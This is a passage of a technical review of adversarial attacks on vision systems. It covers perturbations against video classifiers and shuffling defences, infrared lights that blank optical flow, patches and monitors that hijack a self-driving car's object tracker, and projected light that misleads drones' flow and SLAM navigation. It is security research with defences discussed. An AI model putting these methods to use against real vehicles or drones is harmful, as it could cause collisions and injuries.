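Perturbations turned out to be much more fragile. Hwang and colleagues used I-FGSM, the repeated sign-gradient attack, with a limit of 4 grey levels. They identified two reasons for the fragility:

- The changes from frame to frame add to the attack's strength. When they forced the perturbation to be identical in every frame, I3D's accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.
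- Each frame's perturbation works mainly at its own position in the clip. When they filled an attacked clip with copies of one of its frames, I3D's accuracy rose to 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% for clean copies.

Their defence replaces short runs of frames with runs that start at a random nearby position. For example, if the runs are 3 frames long and can move by up to 4 frames, frames 14 to 16 might replace frames 10 to 12. The network classifies ten shuffled versions of each video, and the defence combines the results. The table gives accuracy on the same 1,900 videos, where accuracy without an attack or defence is 100%.

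| Network | No attack, shuffled (%) | I-FGSM, no defence (%) | I-FGSM, shuffled (%) | Flicker, no defence (%) | Flicker, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7 | 0.3 | 94.1 | 29.3 | 82.8 |
| SlowFast | 95.9 | 2.3 | 89.1 | 36.1 | 80.4 |
| ir-CSN | 88.1 | 8.3 | 70.3 | 31.9 | 71.2 |
| X3D | 90.8 | 1.8 | 37.6 | 36.7 | 73.3 |

The defence nearly neutralises I-FGSM on I3D with little downside, but it fails on most videos for X3D, where a perturbation made for one frame also works at other positions. Hwang and colleagues could see the attacked videos when they chose the length and range of the moves for each network, so the figures somewhat overstate the defence's effectiveness.

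They also tested an adaptive attack, which accounts for the defence by averaging over random shuffles, and concluded that shuffling resists it, but their results don't support this. The adaptive attack did less damage than plain I-FGSM, which ignores the defence, on all four defended networks. On I3D, accuracy was 97.6% under the adaptive attack and 94.1% under the plain one. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the adaptive attack must have been poorly optimised.

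### Why attacks transfer poorly between video models

The dependence on position also makes it harder to attack an unknown network. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, asked whether different classifiers rely on the same frames. They measured a frame's importance in several ways, one of which was to blank it out and record how much the network's loss rose. Then they ranked the frames by importance for each of six networks and compared the rankings using

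$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{T(T^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between frame $j$'s ranks in two networks and $T$ is the number of frames. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0. For a clip of four frames, swapping the top two ranks and the bottom two gives $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Across 400 clips, the correlations between the networks were low. A perturbation that concentrates on the frames most important to one network may therefore miss those that matter to another.

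Their remedy was to compute the gradient for several versions of the clip, each shifted in time, then undo the shifts and average:

$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\, R_{-i}\Big(\nabla J\big(R_i(x+\delta)\big)\Big).$$

Here $R_i$ shifts the clip cyclically by $i$ frames, $J$ is the network's loss, and the weights $w_i$ are larger for small shifts. With $L = 7$, the attacker averages 15 gradients, so the perturbation depends less on any one frame's position. Shifts, which Li and colleagues had used to cope with an unknown starting point, also help here when the network is unknown.

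With changes of up to 16 grey levels, the attack fooled networks it was not made for on an average of 61.56% of clips from Kinetics-400, a standard dataset of human actions, and 48.60% of clips from UCF-101. Adding the shifts to an existing ten-step attack raised its average success on Kinetics-400 from 40.60% to 63.50%. The benefit was small when the attacker used TPN, a network that seems less sensitive to the timing of frames. In one comparison, a single large step succeeded on 66.80% of clips, but ten smaller steps succeeded on only 51.35% because the extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the attacker's own network.

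Low correlations offer little protection when two models share an origin. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack computed on VideoMAE, a public model that developers adapt to many tasks. One adaptation, AdaTAD, finds when actions begin and end in a long video. The attack used no information about this task, yet it cut AdaTAD's accuracy from 53.17% to 3.05%. The best earlier attack cut it to 14.17%.

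### Attacks that overcame shuffling

Later attacks defeated the shuffling defence. One of them, temporal translation, trains a perturbation over many time shifts, which makes it less sensitive to being moved. *VideoPure* (2025) reports that, on one combination of network and dataset, shuffling lost 71.2% of its accuracy when temporal translation replaced an ordinary attack. Shuffling also performed poorly against an attack that took the defence into account. Both tests limited the perturbation to 4 grey levels, as Hwang and colleagues did, so a larger perturbation can't explain the difference.

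An attacker can also put the same pattern in every frame, since reordering the frames then leaves the pattern unchanged. Hwang and colleagues found that their identical-frame perturbations were weaker than the changing ones but still fooled the undefended networks on 72% to 92% of the videos. They did not report how well shuffling worked against the identical-frame perturbations. In *FeatureFool*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) later tested a repeated pattern against shuffling. It still fooled C3D and I3D on 62% to 66% of videos, compared with 70% to 74% without the defence.

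The most recent comparison is *VCR-Bench* by Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), who attacked 19 classifiers on 100 videos and adapted the attacks to the defences where possible. Under I-FGSM with a limit of 8 grey levels, average accuracy was 5.2% without a defence and 5.3% with shuffling. Shuffling helped more against an attack from image-quality research, raising accuracy from 9.2% to 24.9%, but rotating the frames raised it to 58.0%. Shuffling is therefore useful mainly against attackers who don't expect it.

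Newer classifiers are not much safer. Average attack success in *VCR-Bench* ranged from 49.5% for TAdaFormer to 76.9% for R(2+1)D. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate without an attack, at 86.7%, but attacks on it succeeded 68.9% of the time. These averages make the networks look more robust than they are because they include weak attacks. Across all networks, I-FGSM succeeded on 93.0% of videos, while an attack that slightly warps the frames succeeded on 9.6%. With 100 videos, differences of a few points between networks mean little. The benchmark's 14 attacks do not include flicker, so the results don't show how well current classifiers would withstand a flickering lamp.

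### Infrared light against flow networks

Changing light can also interfere with motion estimation directly. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, published in July 2026, describes infrared lights on a moving object that are meant to hide its motion from a fixed camera. People can't see infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as brightness. If the light changes between frames, a point on the object looks bright in one frame and dark in the next. This violates brightness constancy, so a network that matches features may find no good match for the point or may match it to the wrong point.

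The researchers can't calculate gradients through a physical lamp, so they searched for harmful brightness sequences by trial and error on the real equipment. They then trained a small network on the results to choose each new setting fast enough for live use. The search rewarded blank flow, confusing flow and large changes in brightness between frames. Removing the reward for brightness changes weakened the attack more than removing either of the others, and the object's outline stayed visible in RAFT's output. This supports their explanation that the attack works by breaking brightness constancy.

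They tested the attack on RAFT and PWC-Net with lights on a plastic plate that moved along a track in a dark enclosure with adjustable lighting. The camera was 30 to 120 centimetres away and filmed at 30 frames per second, and the plate moved at 6 to 33 centimetres per second.

Their main measure, average invisibility, approaches 1 as the flow field becomes blank. On RAFT, it fell from 0.929 at the lowest speed to 0.838 at the highest, and PWC-Net's results were almost the same. Distance made little difference, with RAFT scores between 0.853 and 0.896. The attack worked best in moderate light, because bright surroundings mask the infrared.

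These scores mean little without knowing how visible the plate was before the attack. Much of the picture is still background, which counts as invisible anyway. The paper gives this baseline only in a test that varied RAFT's number of updates:

| RAFT updates | Invisibility, no attack | Invisibility, attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| 9 | 0.813 | 0.935 |
| 12 | 0.820 | 0.919 |
| 15 | 0.814 | 0.912 |

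With 12 updates, the distance from a blank result fell from 0.180 to 0.081. If the score is proportional to visible motion, the attack hid a little over half of that motion. The effect is real, but the score of 0.919 makes it look nearly total. The decline in the score at higher speeds is also hard to interpret, because a faster plate would produce more visible motion even without an attack.

A second measure, imperceptibility, is harder to defend. The researchers say high values indicate chaotic flow, but they define it as one minus the average variance within small windows, so smooth or blank flow scores highest. The values of 0.95 to 0.99 are therefore not evidence that the flow was chaotic. The researchers also didn't compare their lights with lights that blink at random. Random changes accounted for about half of the success of the flicker attack on classifiers, and the same could be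 true here.

The paper's opening illustration shows a car with infrared lights escaping traffic monitoring, and the researchers warn of danger to autonomous driving, but they tested neither. A car is much larger than the plate, and daylight would compete with the lights. Most ordinary colour cameras also have a filter that blocks infrared, although many surveillance cameras move it aside at night.

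The attack is also harder against a camera on a moving vehicle, because blank flow hides an object only if the background is still. When the camera moves, the road and buildings produce flow across most of the image, and an object with no flow would stand out.

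## Misleading a car's object tracker in a few frames

A flow network usually recovers as soon as an attacker's lamp goes out and its input frames are clean again. The object tracker in a self-driving car recovers more slowly because it carries information about each object from frame to frame. This memory smooths over the detector's mistakes, but it can also make an error in a few frames last for a second or two.

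### How a tracker links boxes

In a typical camera-based driving system, a neural network called a detector draws a box around each vehicle or pedestrian. It processes each frame separately, so its output doesn't link a car in one frame to the same car in the next. A multiple-object tracker makes that link and keeps a track for each object, consisting of an identity number, a position and a velocity. The planning software uses these tracks, along with the car's estimate of its own position, to predict where each object will go.

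Most trackers predict motion with a Kalman filter, which combines each prediction with the latest measurement. In one dimension, for a track at position $x$ with velocity $v$ per frame, it predicts

$$\hat x = x + v.$$

If the detector then reports the object at $z$, the filter corrects both numbers:

$$x \leftarrow \hat x + K_x (z - \hat x), \qquad v \leftarrow v + K_v (z - \hat x).$$

The gains $K_x$ and $K_v$ depend on the noise level assumed for the detections. A higher level makes the gains smaller, which gives more weight to the prediction.

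Before the correction, the tracker decides which box belongs to which track. It usually compares boxes by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two equal boxes of width $w$, one shifted sideways by $d$, this ratio is $(w-d)/(w+d)$. An assignment method, usually the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best overall pairing, and the tracker rejects pairs that overlap too little.

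The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes the track after $R$ frames without a match. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended values of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

### Why hiding an object is difficult

With those settings, an attacker who wants to erase a tracked car must hide it from the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate above 98%, which no existing attack had reached. If the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, even a 98.3% rate is too low, because it gives only a 36% chance of 60 successes in a row.

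However, the requirement applies only to objects that already have a track. A patch that works from the moment a car comes into view only has to prevent six detections in a row. If it hides the car in 70% of frames, again independently, the chance of six detections in any given six frames is below one in a thousand. In practice, failures cluster. A patch that is too small to work at long range fails in all the early frames, so the tracker starts a track before the patch takes effect.

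### Giving a track a false velocity

Jia and colleagues instead propose tracker hijacking. A patch on the back of a vehicle makes the detector drop the real box and report a similar one shifted slightly in a direction the attacker chooses. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track, and the Kalman filter treats the shift as motion. The attacker then hides the vehicle from the detector for a frame or two while the track drifts away. When the real box returns, it no longer matches the track.

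As a toy example, suppose that a car is motionless in the image, the velocity gain is 0.5, and the filter corrects only the velocity. Shifting the box by 10 pixels gives the track a velocity of 5 pixels per frame. After 20 frames without a match, the predicted position is 100 pixels from the real car.

A larger shift needs far fewer frames. Suppose the car is 100 pixels wide and the tracker accepts any overlap of at least 0.3. If the attacker shifts the detected box by 50 pixels in the first frame, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts the false box and its velocity estimate becomes 25 pixels per frame. The attacker then hides the car in the second and third frames, which brings the number of altered frames to three. In the fourth frame, the predicted box is 75 pixels off and its overlap with the real box is 25/175, or 0.14, so the tracker rejects the match.

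To find the best shift, Jia and colleagues move the false box step by step in the chosen direction and stop at the last position where the tracker still matches it to the track. They also require the box to overlap the patch, since a patch affects nearby detections most easily.

A move-in attack shifts the track of a parked car into the road, so that the car seems to cut in front of the victim, which may brake hard and be hit from behind. A move-out attack shifts the track of the car ahead out of the lane, and the victim may drive into it. With the recommended settings, the false track can last for 2 seconds after its last match, during which a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels 40 metres. But the real car gets a new track 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres, after the detector finds it again.

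### The 2019 results and their weak point

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a set of real driving videos, using the detector YOLOv3. They picked the clips by hand from 100 random ones, 10 for each of the attack's two goals. They counted an attack as successful if the real box no longer matched any existing track after the attack stopped. Success took two to three attacked frames on average. With three attacked frames, the success rate was close to 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car. Hiding alone sometimes worked because the victim's car turned while the target was missing, which made the tracker's prediction wrong.

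Testing a defence one frame at a time would miss most of this attack's effect. If three frames are attacked in a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second, the detector is still correct in 99% of frames. The shifted box has a normal size and a plausible position, and failing to detect a car for two frames looks like an ordinary error. After the attacked frames, every box is correct and only the track is wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend judging attacks and defences by tracking accuracy.

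The 2019 study reported its near-perfect success rate without evaluating its method for generating patches, as Ma, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *WIP*, a 2023 workshop paper. They later explained that the study had specified the box positions by hand. The result therefore shows how easily a tracker goes wrong once someone controls the detector's output, but not whether a patch can provide that control. When Ma and colleagues reproduced the patch method, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and none of their physical ones. They stood to benefit from a weak baseline, but Qi Alfred Chen is an author of both the original study and the criticism.

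### ControlLoc: from chosen boxes to a real patch

In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to produce the false box with a physical patch. Their attacker knows the detector's weights and roughly how much overlap the tracker requires, but doesn't need to know which Kalman filter it uses. The attacker also controls the vehicle that carries the patch.

The attacker first searches the back of the vehicle for the place where a patch has the most influence. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 85% of the time at the chosen places and 20% at random ones. The attacker then trains the patch with two losses. The score loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ raises the detector's confidence in the false box and lowers it for the real one, while the regression loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ adjusts the false box's position and shape.

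The 2019 method added its two losses together. Ma and colleagues found that this fails because the false box starts with very low confidence, which gives the optimiser little gradient to work with, and the other loss dominates. Their method uses one loss at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_r & \text{if the detector reports the false box and not the real one,} \\ \mathcal{L}_s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

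In digital tests with four detectors and four trackers, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. The patches covered about 12% of the target vehicle in the image.

Ma and colleagues fixed printed patches to a sedan for their physical tests in 2024. The version they published in October 2025 uses a monitor instead, because the attack needs one pattern to shift the bounding box and another to hide the car. They inserted one frame of the first pattern and three of the second into an ordinary advertising video. In both years, they ran the detector and tracker from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on recordings of the patch.

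| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | printed, 74 cm square | 32-inch monitor |
| Recorded videos | 40 | 360 |
| Hijacking success, move-in (%) | 80 | 87 |
| Hijacking success, move-out (%) | 75 | 70.5 |
| Unnecessary stops in simulation, move-in (%) | 91.3 | 82.9 |
| Collisions in simulation, move-out (%) | 71.3 | 72.1 |

The hijacking succeeded in 77.5% of the 2024 videos and 79% of the 2025 ones. The later figure is more reliable, since it comes from nine times as many videos and more varied conditions. The monitor worked best under cloud, with a success rate of 87%. The rate fell to 77% in sunshine, which washed out the picture, and to 73% at night, when the screen caused glare.

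The 2025 version says that static printed patches can't meet the attack's requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the 77.5% reported for printed patches a year earlier. A monitor is also more conspicuous, although the attacker can disguise it as a mobile advertisement.

### From a false track to a crash

To measure the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. They fed the driving software the false tracks' speed, duration and position from the physical tests, rather than simulating the patch itself. Without an attack, the simulated car had no collisions or unnecessary stops.

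Move-out attacks generally worked better at high speeds, because at low speeds the false track could expire before the car reached the vehicle ahead. Move-in attacks worked less well at high speeds, because the car could pass before the false track had moved in front of it.

The 2025 version gives inconsistent figures. Its detailed results give an average of 77.5%, as in the table, but its abstract gives a collision rate of 72.5% and an emergency-stop rate of 96.3%, which average 84.4%. The collision rates nearly agree, so the main uncertainty is how often a move-in attack stops the car.

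These percentages also seem to describe what happens after a successful hijacking, in which case the chance that an attempt leads to a crash would be lower. Multiplying the 70.5% success rate on video by the 72.1% collision rate gives about 51% for move-out attacks, and about 72% for move-in attacks by the same calculation. These estimates are rough because the two rates may not be independent. Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial car, and they cite earlier research in which adversarial attacks generally had limited effects on commercial systems.

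### Shorter memory and other defences

Shortening the tracker's memory limits how long a false track lasts. Jia and colleagues also tested settings of $R = 5$ and $H = 2$, under which an unmatched track lasts a sixth of a second instead of 2 seconds. Hijacking still took two to three frames. But the shorter memory makes the simpler attack practical, because an attacker can erase a tracked car by hiding it for only five frames. Ma and colleagues suggest handling unmatched tracks more strictly, such as by giving each track a confidence score, but acknowledge that false alarms and missed objects remain a problem.

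They also tested three defences that look for inconsistencies:

- PercepGuard checks whether an object moves like others of its class. The attack evaded it in 98.8% of cases, since a hijacked track still moves like a car.
- PhySense also examines an object's appearance and its interactions with other objects. The attack evaded it in 89.2% of cases.
- VOGUES, designed for following a single object, raised false alarms in 95% of harmless cases when it had to handle several.

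Blurring the image stopped some attacks but also made the detector less accurate.

A better motion model can help against some attackers. StrongSORT, a 2023 tracker, sets the noise its Kalman filter assumes based on the detector's confidence in each box. The ControlLoc attack still hijacked it in 97.5% of digital tests, perhaps because its patches are trained to give the false box high confidence.

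StrongSORT did much better in the real-world tests in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025). The attacker deceives the tracker by moving, without using a patch. For example, a person hurries up behind a pedestrian and stops abruptly. The Kalman filter predicts that the person will keep going, so the predicted position is close to the pedestrian, and the tracker may swap their identities.

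In simulation, computed paths fooled SORT, a simple tracker from 2016, every time and five other trackers in 45% to 93% of runs. People who performed the manoeuvres in front of a real camera succeeded at most 45% of the time. Trackers also mixed up identities in 14% to 20% of comparable encounters without an attack, so the manoeuvres account for only part of these success rates. StrongSORT failed in only one of six real-world settings, where it failed in 15% of attempts, but the computed paths fooled it in 77% to 85% of simulated runs.

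### Attacks that last longer, and newer trackers

In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) also tested whether trackers can tolerate errors that continue for many frames. They altered 300 consecutive frames of simulated driving so that the detector reported many false boxes. False boxes were rare in the first few frames, and the trackers were largely unaffected. Over the whole attack, HOTA, a percentage score for how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their identities, fell from 53–56% to 15–17% for four trackers using YOLOv3. With the newer YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. The trackers' memory therefore gave little protection against sustained errors, and hijacking shows that it can also prolong the effect of brief ones.

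False boxes can also slow a tracker down. Its matching step can take time proportional to the cube of the number of boxes or tracks, whichever is larger. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that increased the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 on a computer designed for robots and vehicles. Tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame, which is longer than four frames last at 30 frames per second. The detector took no longer to run, so timing it alone would not reveal the attack.

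Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter and separate matching step with a memory of learned features that they pass from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked two of them, MOTR and Samba, on videos of dense crowds. A hijacking attack reduced MOTR's HOTA from 55.1% to 43.6% and Samba's from 62.5% to 54.7%. An attack designed for this kind of memory reduced Samba's to 46.9%, but was only slightly stronger than hijacking on MOTR. Learned memory is therefore vulnerable too, though these scores cover whole crowds and don't measure how easily an attacker could shift the tracked position of one chosen car.

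### What lidar and radar can correct

A lidar scanner measures distance with laser light, so a pattern on a monitor can't directly shift the vehicle's position in the lidar data. Whether this stops the attack depends on how the car combines its sensors. Ma and colleagues tested Apollo's method, which fuses separate camera and lidar results. The attack still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated runs when the camera was the main sensor, almost the same as the 77.5% average without fusion. The system could often correct the error when lidar was the main sensor, but Ma and colleagues give no success rate for that case.

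The paper discusses radar-based emergency braking but does not measure its effect on the attack. During a move-out attack, such a system might detect the real vehicle ahead and prevent a crash or reduce its force. It does not protect against a move-in attack, where the danger is unnecessary braking. To prevent that, the driving software would have to let lidar or radar overrule the camera when it reports an obstacle, but the car might then ignore a real obstacle that the other sensor had missed.

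## Drones and vehicles that find their position by camera

An attack on a car's tracker gives the car a false position for another road user. An attack on a drone or robot that navigates by camera can also distort its estimate of its own position. Its controller then corrects for an error that doesn't exist and moves the machine off course.

### How a drone hovers by optical flow

Draughts can push a hovering drone sideways. Some small drones correct for this with a downward-facing camera, as MathWorks' *Optical Flow with Parrot Minidrones* explains. The software treats the ground as stationary, so if the ground appears to move right, it calculates that the drone has drifted left and steers it back.

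To do this, it has to convert pixels into speed. From height $Z$, a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels sees a sideways movement of $D$ metres as $fD/Z$ pixels. A flow of $u$ pixels per frame at $r$ frames per second therefore corresponds to a speed over the ground of

$$V = \frac{u\,Z}{f}\, r.$$

Suppose a drone flies at a height of 2 metres with a camera that has a focal length of 400 pixels and films 30 frames per second. One pixel covers 2/400 metres of ground, or 5 millimetres. A false flow of 2 pixels per frame therefore looks like motion of 1 centimetre per frame, or 0.3 metres per second. A controller that keeps correcting for it moves the drone 18 metres in a minute.

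If an attacker shifts the image data by 2 pixels, the error in the drone's speed estimate grows with height, reaching 1.5 metres per second at 10 metres. When a pattern of light slides across the floor at 0.3 metres per second, the drone measures that same speed from any height.

Rotation causes errors in this calculation, as it does in estimates of time to contact. If the drone in the example tilts by 1 degree between frames, the image shifts by about 7 pixels, more than three times the false flow. Drones tilt whenever they accelerate sideways, so they need a gyroscope to measure the rotation and subtract its effect. *Optical Flow and IMU Fusion for Drone Horizontal Velocity Control* (Belfadel, Cain and colleagues, 2025) combines flow with data from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains gyroscopes and accelerometers.

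### Steering a drone with moving light

Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, showed that an attacker can use this correction to steer a drone. They attacked the Lucas-Kanade method, a classical way to compute flow. It starts from the brightness constancy equation and assumes that all $n$ pixels in a small window move together. Each pixel $q_i$ then contributes one equation for the same two unknowns:

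$$I_x(q_i)\,u + I_y(q_i)\,v = -I_t(q_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

There are more equations than unknowns, so usually no single motion satisfies them all, and the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. If $A$ is the matrix whose rows are the pairs $(I_x, I_y)$ and $b$ is the list of values $-I_t$, the solution is $(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top b$. The inverse exists only if the brightness in the window varies in more than one direction. This is true of a corner but not of a stripe, where the aperture problem arises again.

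Drones first search the camera image for corners and compute optical flow only at those corners. The Shi-Tomasi corner detector is the usual choice, according to Brighente's University of Padua lecture *Drones Security and Privacy*. The drone then averages the displacements of all the corners.

Brighente lists three conditions for a successful attack on a sensor, and moving light can meet all of them:

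- The attacker can change what the sensor measures. A battery-powered projector or an array of lasers can put a pattern on the ground.
- The system accepts the change as valid input. Sharp edges of light look like corners to the detector.
- The drone responds in a way that the attacker can use. It follows the pattern, so sweeping the light across the floor steers it.

Davidson and colleagues first measured in simulation how well an attacker could fool the flow calculation, then demonstrated the attack on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter with the APM 2.5 flight controller. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), they projected laser grids onto ground with different textures and moved the grids to create false drift. Both designs date from the early 2010s, so these flights are weak evidence about current drones.

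The attack needs no network weights or gradients, because Lucas-Kanade has nothing to train. The light moves across the floor, and Lucas-Kanade measures that motion correctly. The error comes from assuming that the floor is still, so replacing Lucas-Kanade with a more accurate network would not remove the weakness.

Averaging over corners does limit the attacker's control. Suppose that a share $p$ of the corners belongs to a pattern moving at speed $w$ and the rest to the still floor. For a drone moving at speed $V$ in the same direction, the average apparent speed is

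$$p\,(w - V) + (1-p)(-V) = pw - V.$$

The controller stops correcting when this is zero, at $V = pw$. If half of the corners come from the attacker's pattern and the pattern moves at 0.3 metres per second, the drone moves with it at 0.15 metres per second. On a plain floor, almost all the corners come from the projector. MathWorks warns that the camera may fail to detect movement over a uniform surface or in low light. A bright projected pattern also has the fewest competing corners in those conditions.

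### RANSAC as a defence

As a defence, Davidson and colleagues replaced the average with RANSAC (random sample consensus). The algorithm picks a few measurements at random, works out the motion they imply and counts how many other measurements fit that motion. After many repetitions, it keeps the motion that fits the most measurements and ignores the measurements that don't fit.

The table continues the example with a pattern moving at 0.3 metres per second. It assumes that every corner gives a perfect measurement and belongs either to the pattern or to the still floor.

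| Corners on the attacker's pattern (%) | Drift in a minute, average (m) | Drift in a minute, RANSAC (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 60 | 10.8 | 18 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 18 |

RANSAC removes the error completely as long as most of the detected corners are real. If most of them come from the attacker's pattern, RANSAC discards the real corners and its motion estimate follows the pattern at full speed, a larger error than averaging would give. An attacker who knows about the defence therefore needs a denser pattern or a plainer floor.

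Davidson and colleagues also introduced a weighted version of RANSAC, which they describe as more robust. In general, weights can help RANSAC favor the real corners even when they are outnumbered, but only if other evidence distinguishes them from the false ones. Light adds to the floor's texture without covering it, so some real corners may remain visible. A drone could therefore also treat two large groups of corners moving at different speeds as a reason to land.

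### Errors that add up along a path

A hovering drone only has to cancel its current motion. A robot that follows a route also needs to know where it is. In visual odometry, the position comes from a chain of movements, each consisting of a rotation $R_t$ and a shift $q_t$. Written as matrices, the movements multiply:

$$T = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \begin{pmatrix} R_t & q_t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimated position is the translation part of $T$. Each rotation also turns every later movement, so an early error in direction can throw the position off more than the same error near the end.

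Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, trained patches to exploit this accumulation. They maximised the distance between the estimated and true positions along the path, rather than the error for one pair of frames. A version meant for unfamiliar routes also included every shorter stretch of the path, so the patch would not rely on one starting point.

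Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, a learned system that computes optical flow with a version of PWC-Net and passes it to a second network, which estimates the camera's movement. PWC-Net had resisted the printed patches of Ranjan and colleagues, but those covered less than 5% of the image. Nemcovsky and colleagues placed a 30-metre-square pattern on the side of a building in a rendered city, where it covered 22% of the image on average.

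One set of adversarial patches was trained on 100 simulated flights of about 10 metres, and another on 48 short flights of a DJI Tello drone in an indoor arena. The patches greatly increased the position error on both known and unseen routes, whereas random patterns had little effect.

Another test in the rendered city used the estimated position to guide a simulated drone along 45-metre routes. The attack still caused deviations, so feeding the estimate back into the navigation did not correct them. In all the tests, TartanVO received the true length of each movement, so the patch could corrupt only the direction and rotation. A vehicle would have to obtain that length from another sensor.

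### False landmarks on a billboard

ORB-SLAM, the best-known open-source family of SLAM systems, matches small, distinctive points between frames. It finds them with FAST, a detector that compares a pixel with 16 others on a ring around it. The pixel counts as a corner if at least 9 in a row on the ring are all clearly brighter or all clearly darker than it.

In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) filled a pattern with identical black and white dots. FAST easily selects the dots, but because they look the same, the next step matches them wrongly. Stripes disrupt FlowNetC in a similar way, although ORB-SLAM uses no neural network to compare points. In a roadside test with ORB-SLAM2, all the points outside the pattern matched correctly, but many inside it did not, even though the system used RANSAC to remove bad matches.

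A neural network then hides the dots in an ordinary advertising poster. The attacker films the intended location with the same kind of camera as the victim's, adjusts the poster to the surroundings, and estimates the vehicle's likely path to decide where to put several posters. The attack needs no access to the victim's camera or software. Chen and colleagues tested it on real vehicles, robots and four public datasets and report localisation errors of up to 713%, a worst case that doesn't indicate the outcome of a typical drive.

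They also propose a defence that learns what normal texture looks like, flags unusual areas and chooses more reliable points across several frames. It addresses a basic weakness of these systems, which select points for their contrast without checking whether the points are reliable.

### The Phantom Path Attack

False matches confuse a SLAM system but give the attacker little control over its position estimate. *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) presents the Phantom Path Attack, which is meant to push the estimate in a chosen direction. The attack projects a video of black and white shapes that all move the same way. The shapes must differ from one another so that ORB-SLAM3 keeps matching them correctly. If matching fails, the system loses track of its position and the attacker can no longer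 steer the estimate.

The researchers compared shapes made from random noise with a checkerboard and an artistic pattern. In 900 frames, FAST detected 10.2 million corners in the noise, 1.4 million in the artistic pattern and none in the checkerboard. Where four squares of a checkerboard meet, the ring of pixels that FAST checks crosses two light and two dark sections of about 4 pixels each, so it never contains the required 9 similar pixels in a row. The Shi-Tomasi detector would accept the same point because brightness changes there in two directions. An attacker therefore has to know which detector the drone uses.

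In the basic test, Ebine and colleagues placed a motionless camera in front of the screen, played the video for 30 seconds and recorded how far the estimated position moved. The table gives the shifts in metres. An asterisk means ORB-SLAM3 lost track partway through.

| Distance to screen (m) | Simulation, noise | Simulation, artistic | Real camera at noon, noise | Real camera at noon, artistic |
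|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 124.7 | 38.7* | 231.1 | 243.6 |
| 0.9 | 114.9 | 115.2 | 204.1 | 216.3 |
| 1.0 | 96.8 | 104.8 | 199.8 | 207.8 |
| 1.1 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 176.9 | 171.5 |
| 1.2 | 12.7* | 92.6 | 162.2 | 171.8 |
| 1.3 | 18.3* | 12.5* | 152.3 | 156.3 |

The largest shift, 251.7 metres, came from the artistic pattern at night. Ebine and colleagues chose the noise pattern for their flight test because it has the most corners, but the artistic pattern usually produced a larger shift with about a seventh as many corners. ORB-SLAM3 keeps only a limited number of points per frame, which may be why extra corners don't help. With the noise pattern, the shift was smaller at night at five of the six distances, although Ebine and colleagues suggest that darkness strengthens the attack.

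The distances in metres are less meaningful than the finding that ORB-SLAM3 estimated large movements for a camera that never moved. A single camera can't measure absolute size, because a scene twice as large that passes twice as fast produces the same images. Unless depth or inertial data fix the scale, it depends on how the SLAM system was initialized. The shift also depends on how long the video plays. A shift of 252 metres in 30 seconds is a false speed of 8.4 metres per second.

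In simulation, the attack weakened when the screen filled less than about half of the view. A larger screen therefore works from further away. Ebine and colleagues attribute the real camera's larger shifts to its capturing more of the screen than the simulated camera did.

### From a false position to a crash

Ebine and colleagues then connected ORB-SLAM3 to a simulated drone in a warehouse. The drone started on the floor, 60 metres from a screen, and was meant to fly toward it at a height of 3 metres and a top speed of 5 metres per second. The shapes on the screen moved downward, so ORB-SLAM3 estimated that the drone was rising, and the controller made it descend.

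With a screen 12 metres wide and 9 metres high, the drone ended up about 70 metres below its starting point. Since it had started on the floor, the simulation must have let it pass through the ground. A real drone would have crashed after falling 3 metres, so the 70-metre figure does not indicate how severe a real accident would be. Smaller screens caused smaller deviations. After the drone passed the largest screen, ORB-SLAM3 lost track because the new view did not match its map.

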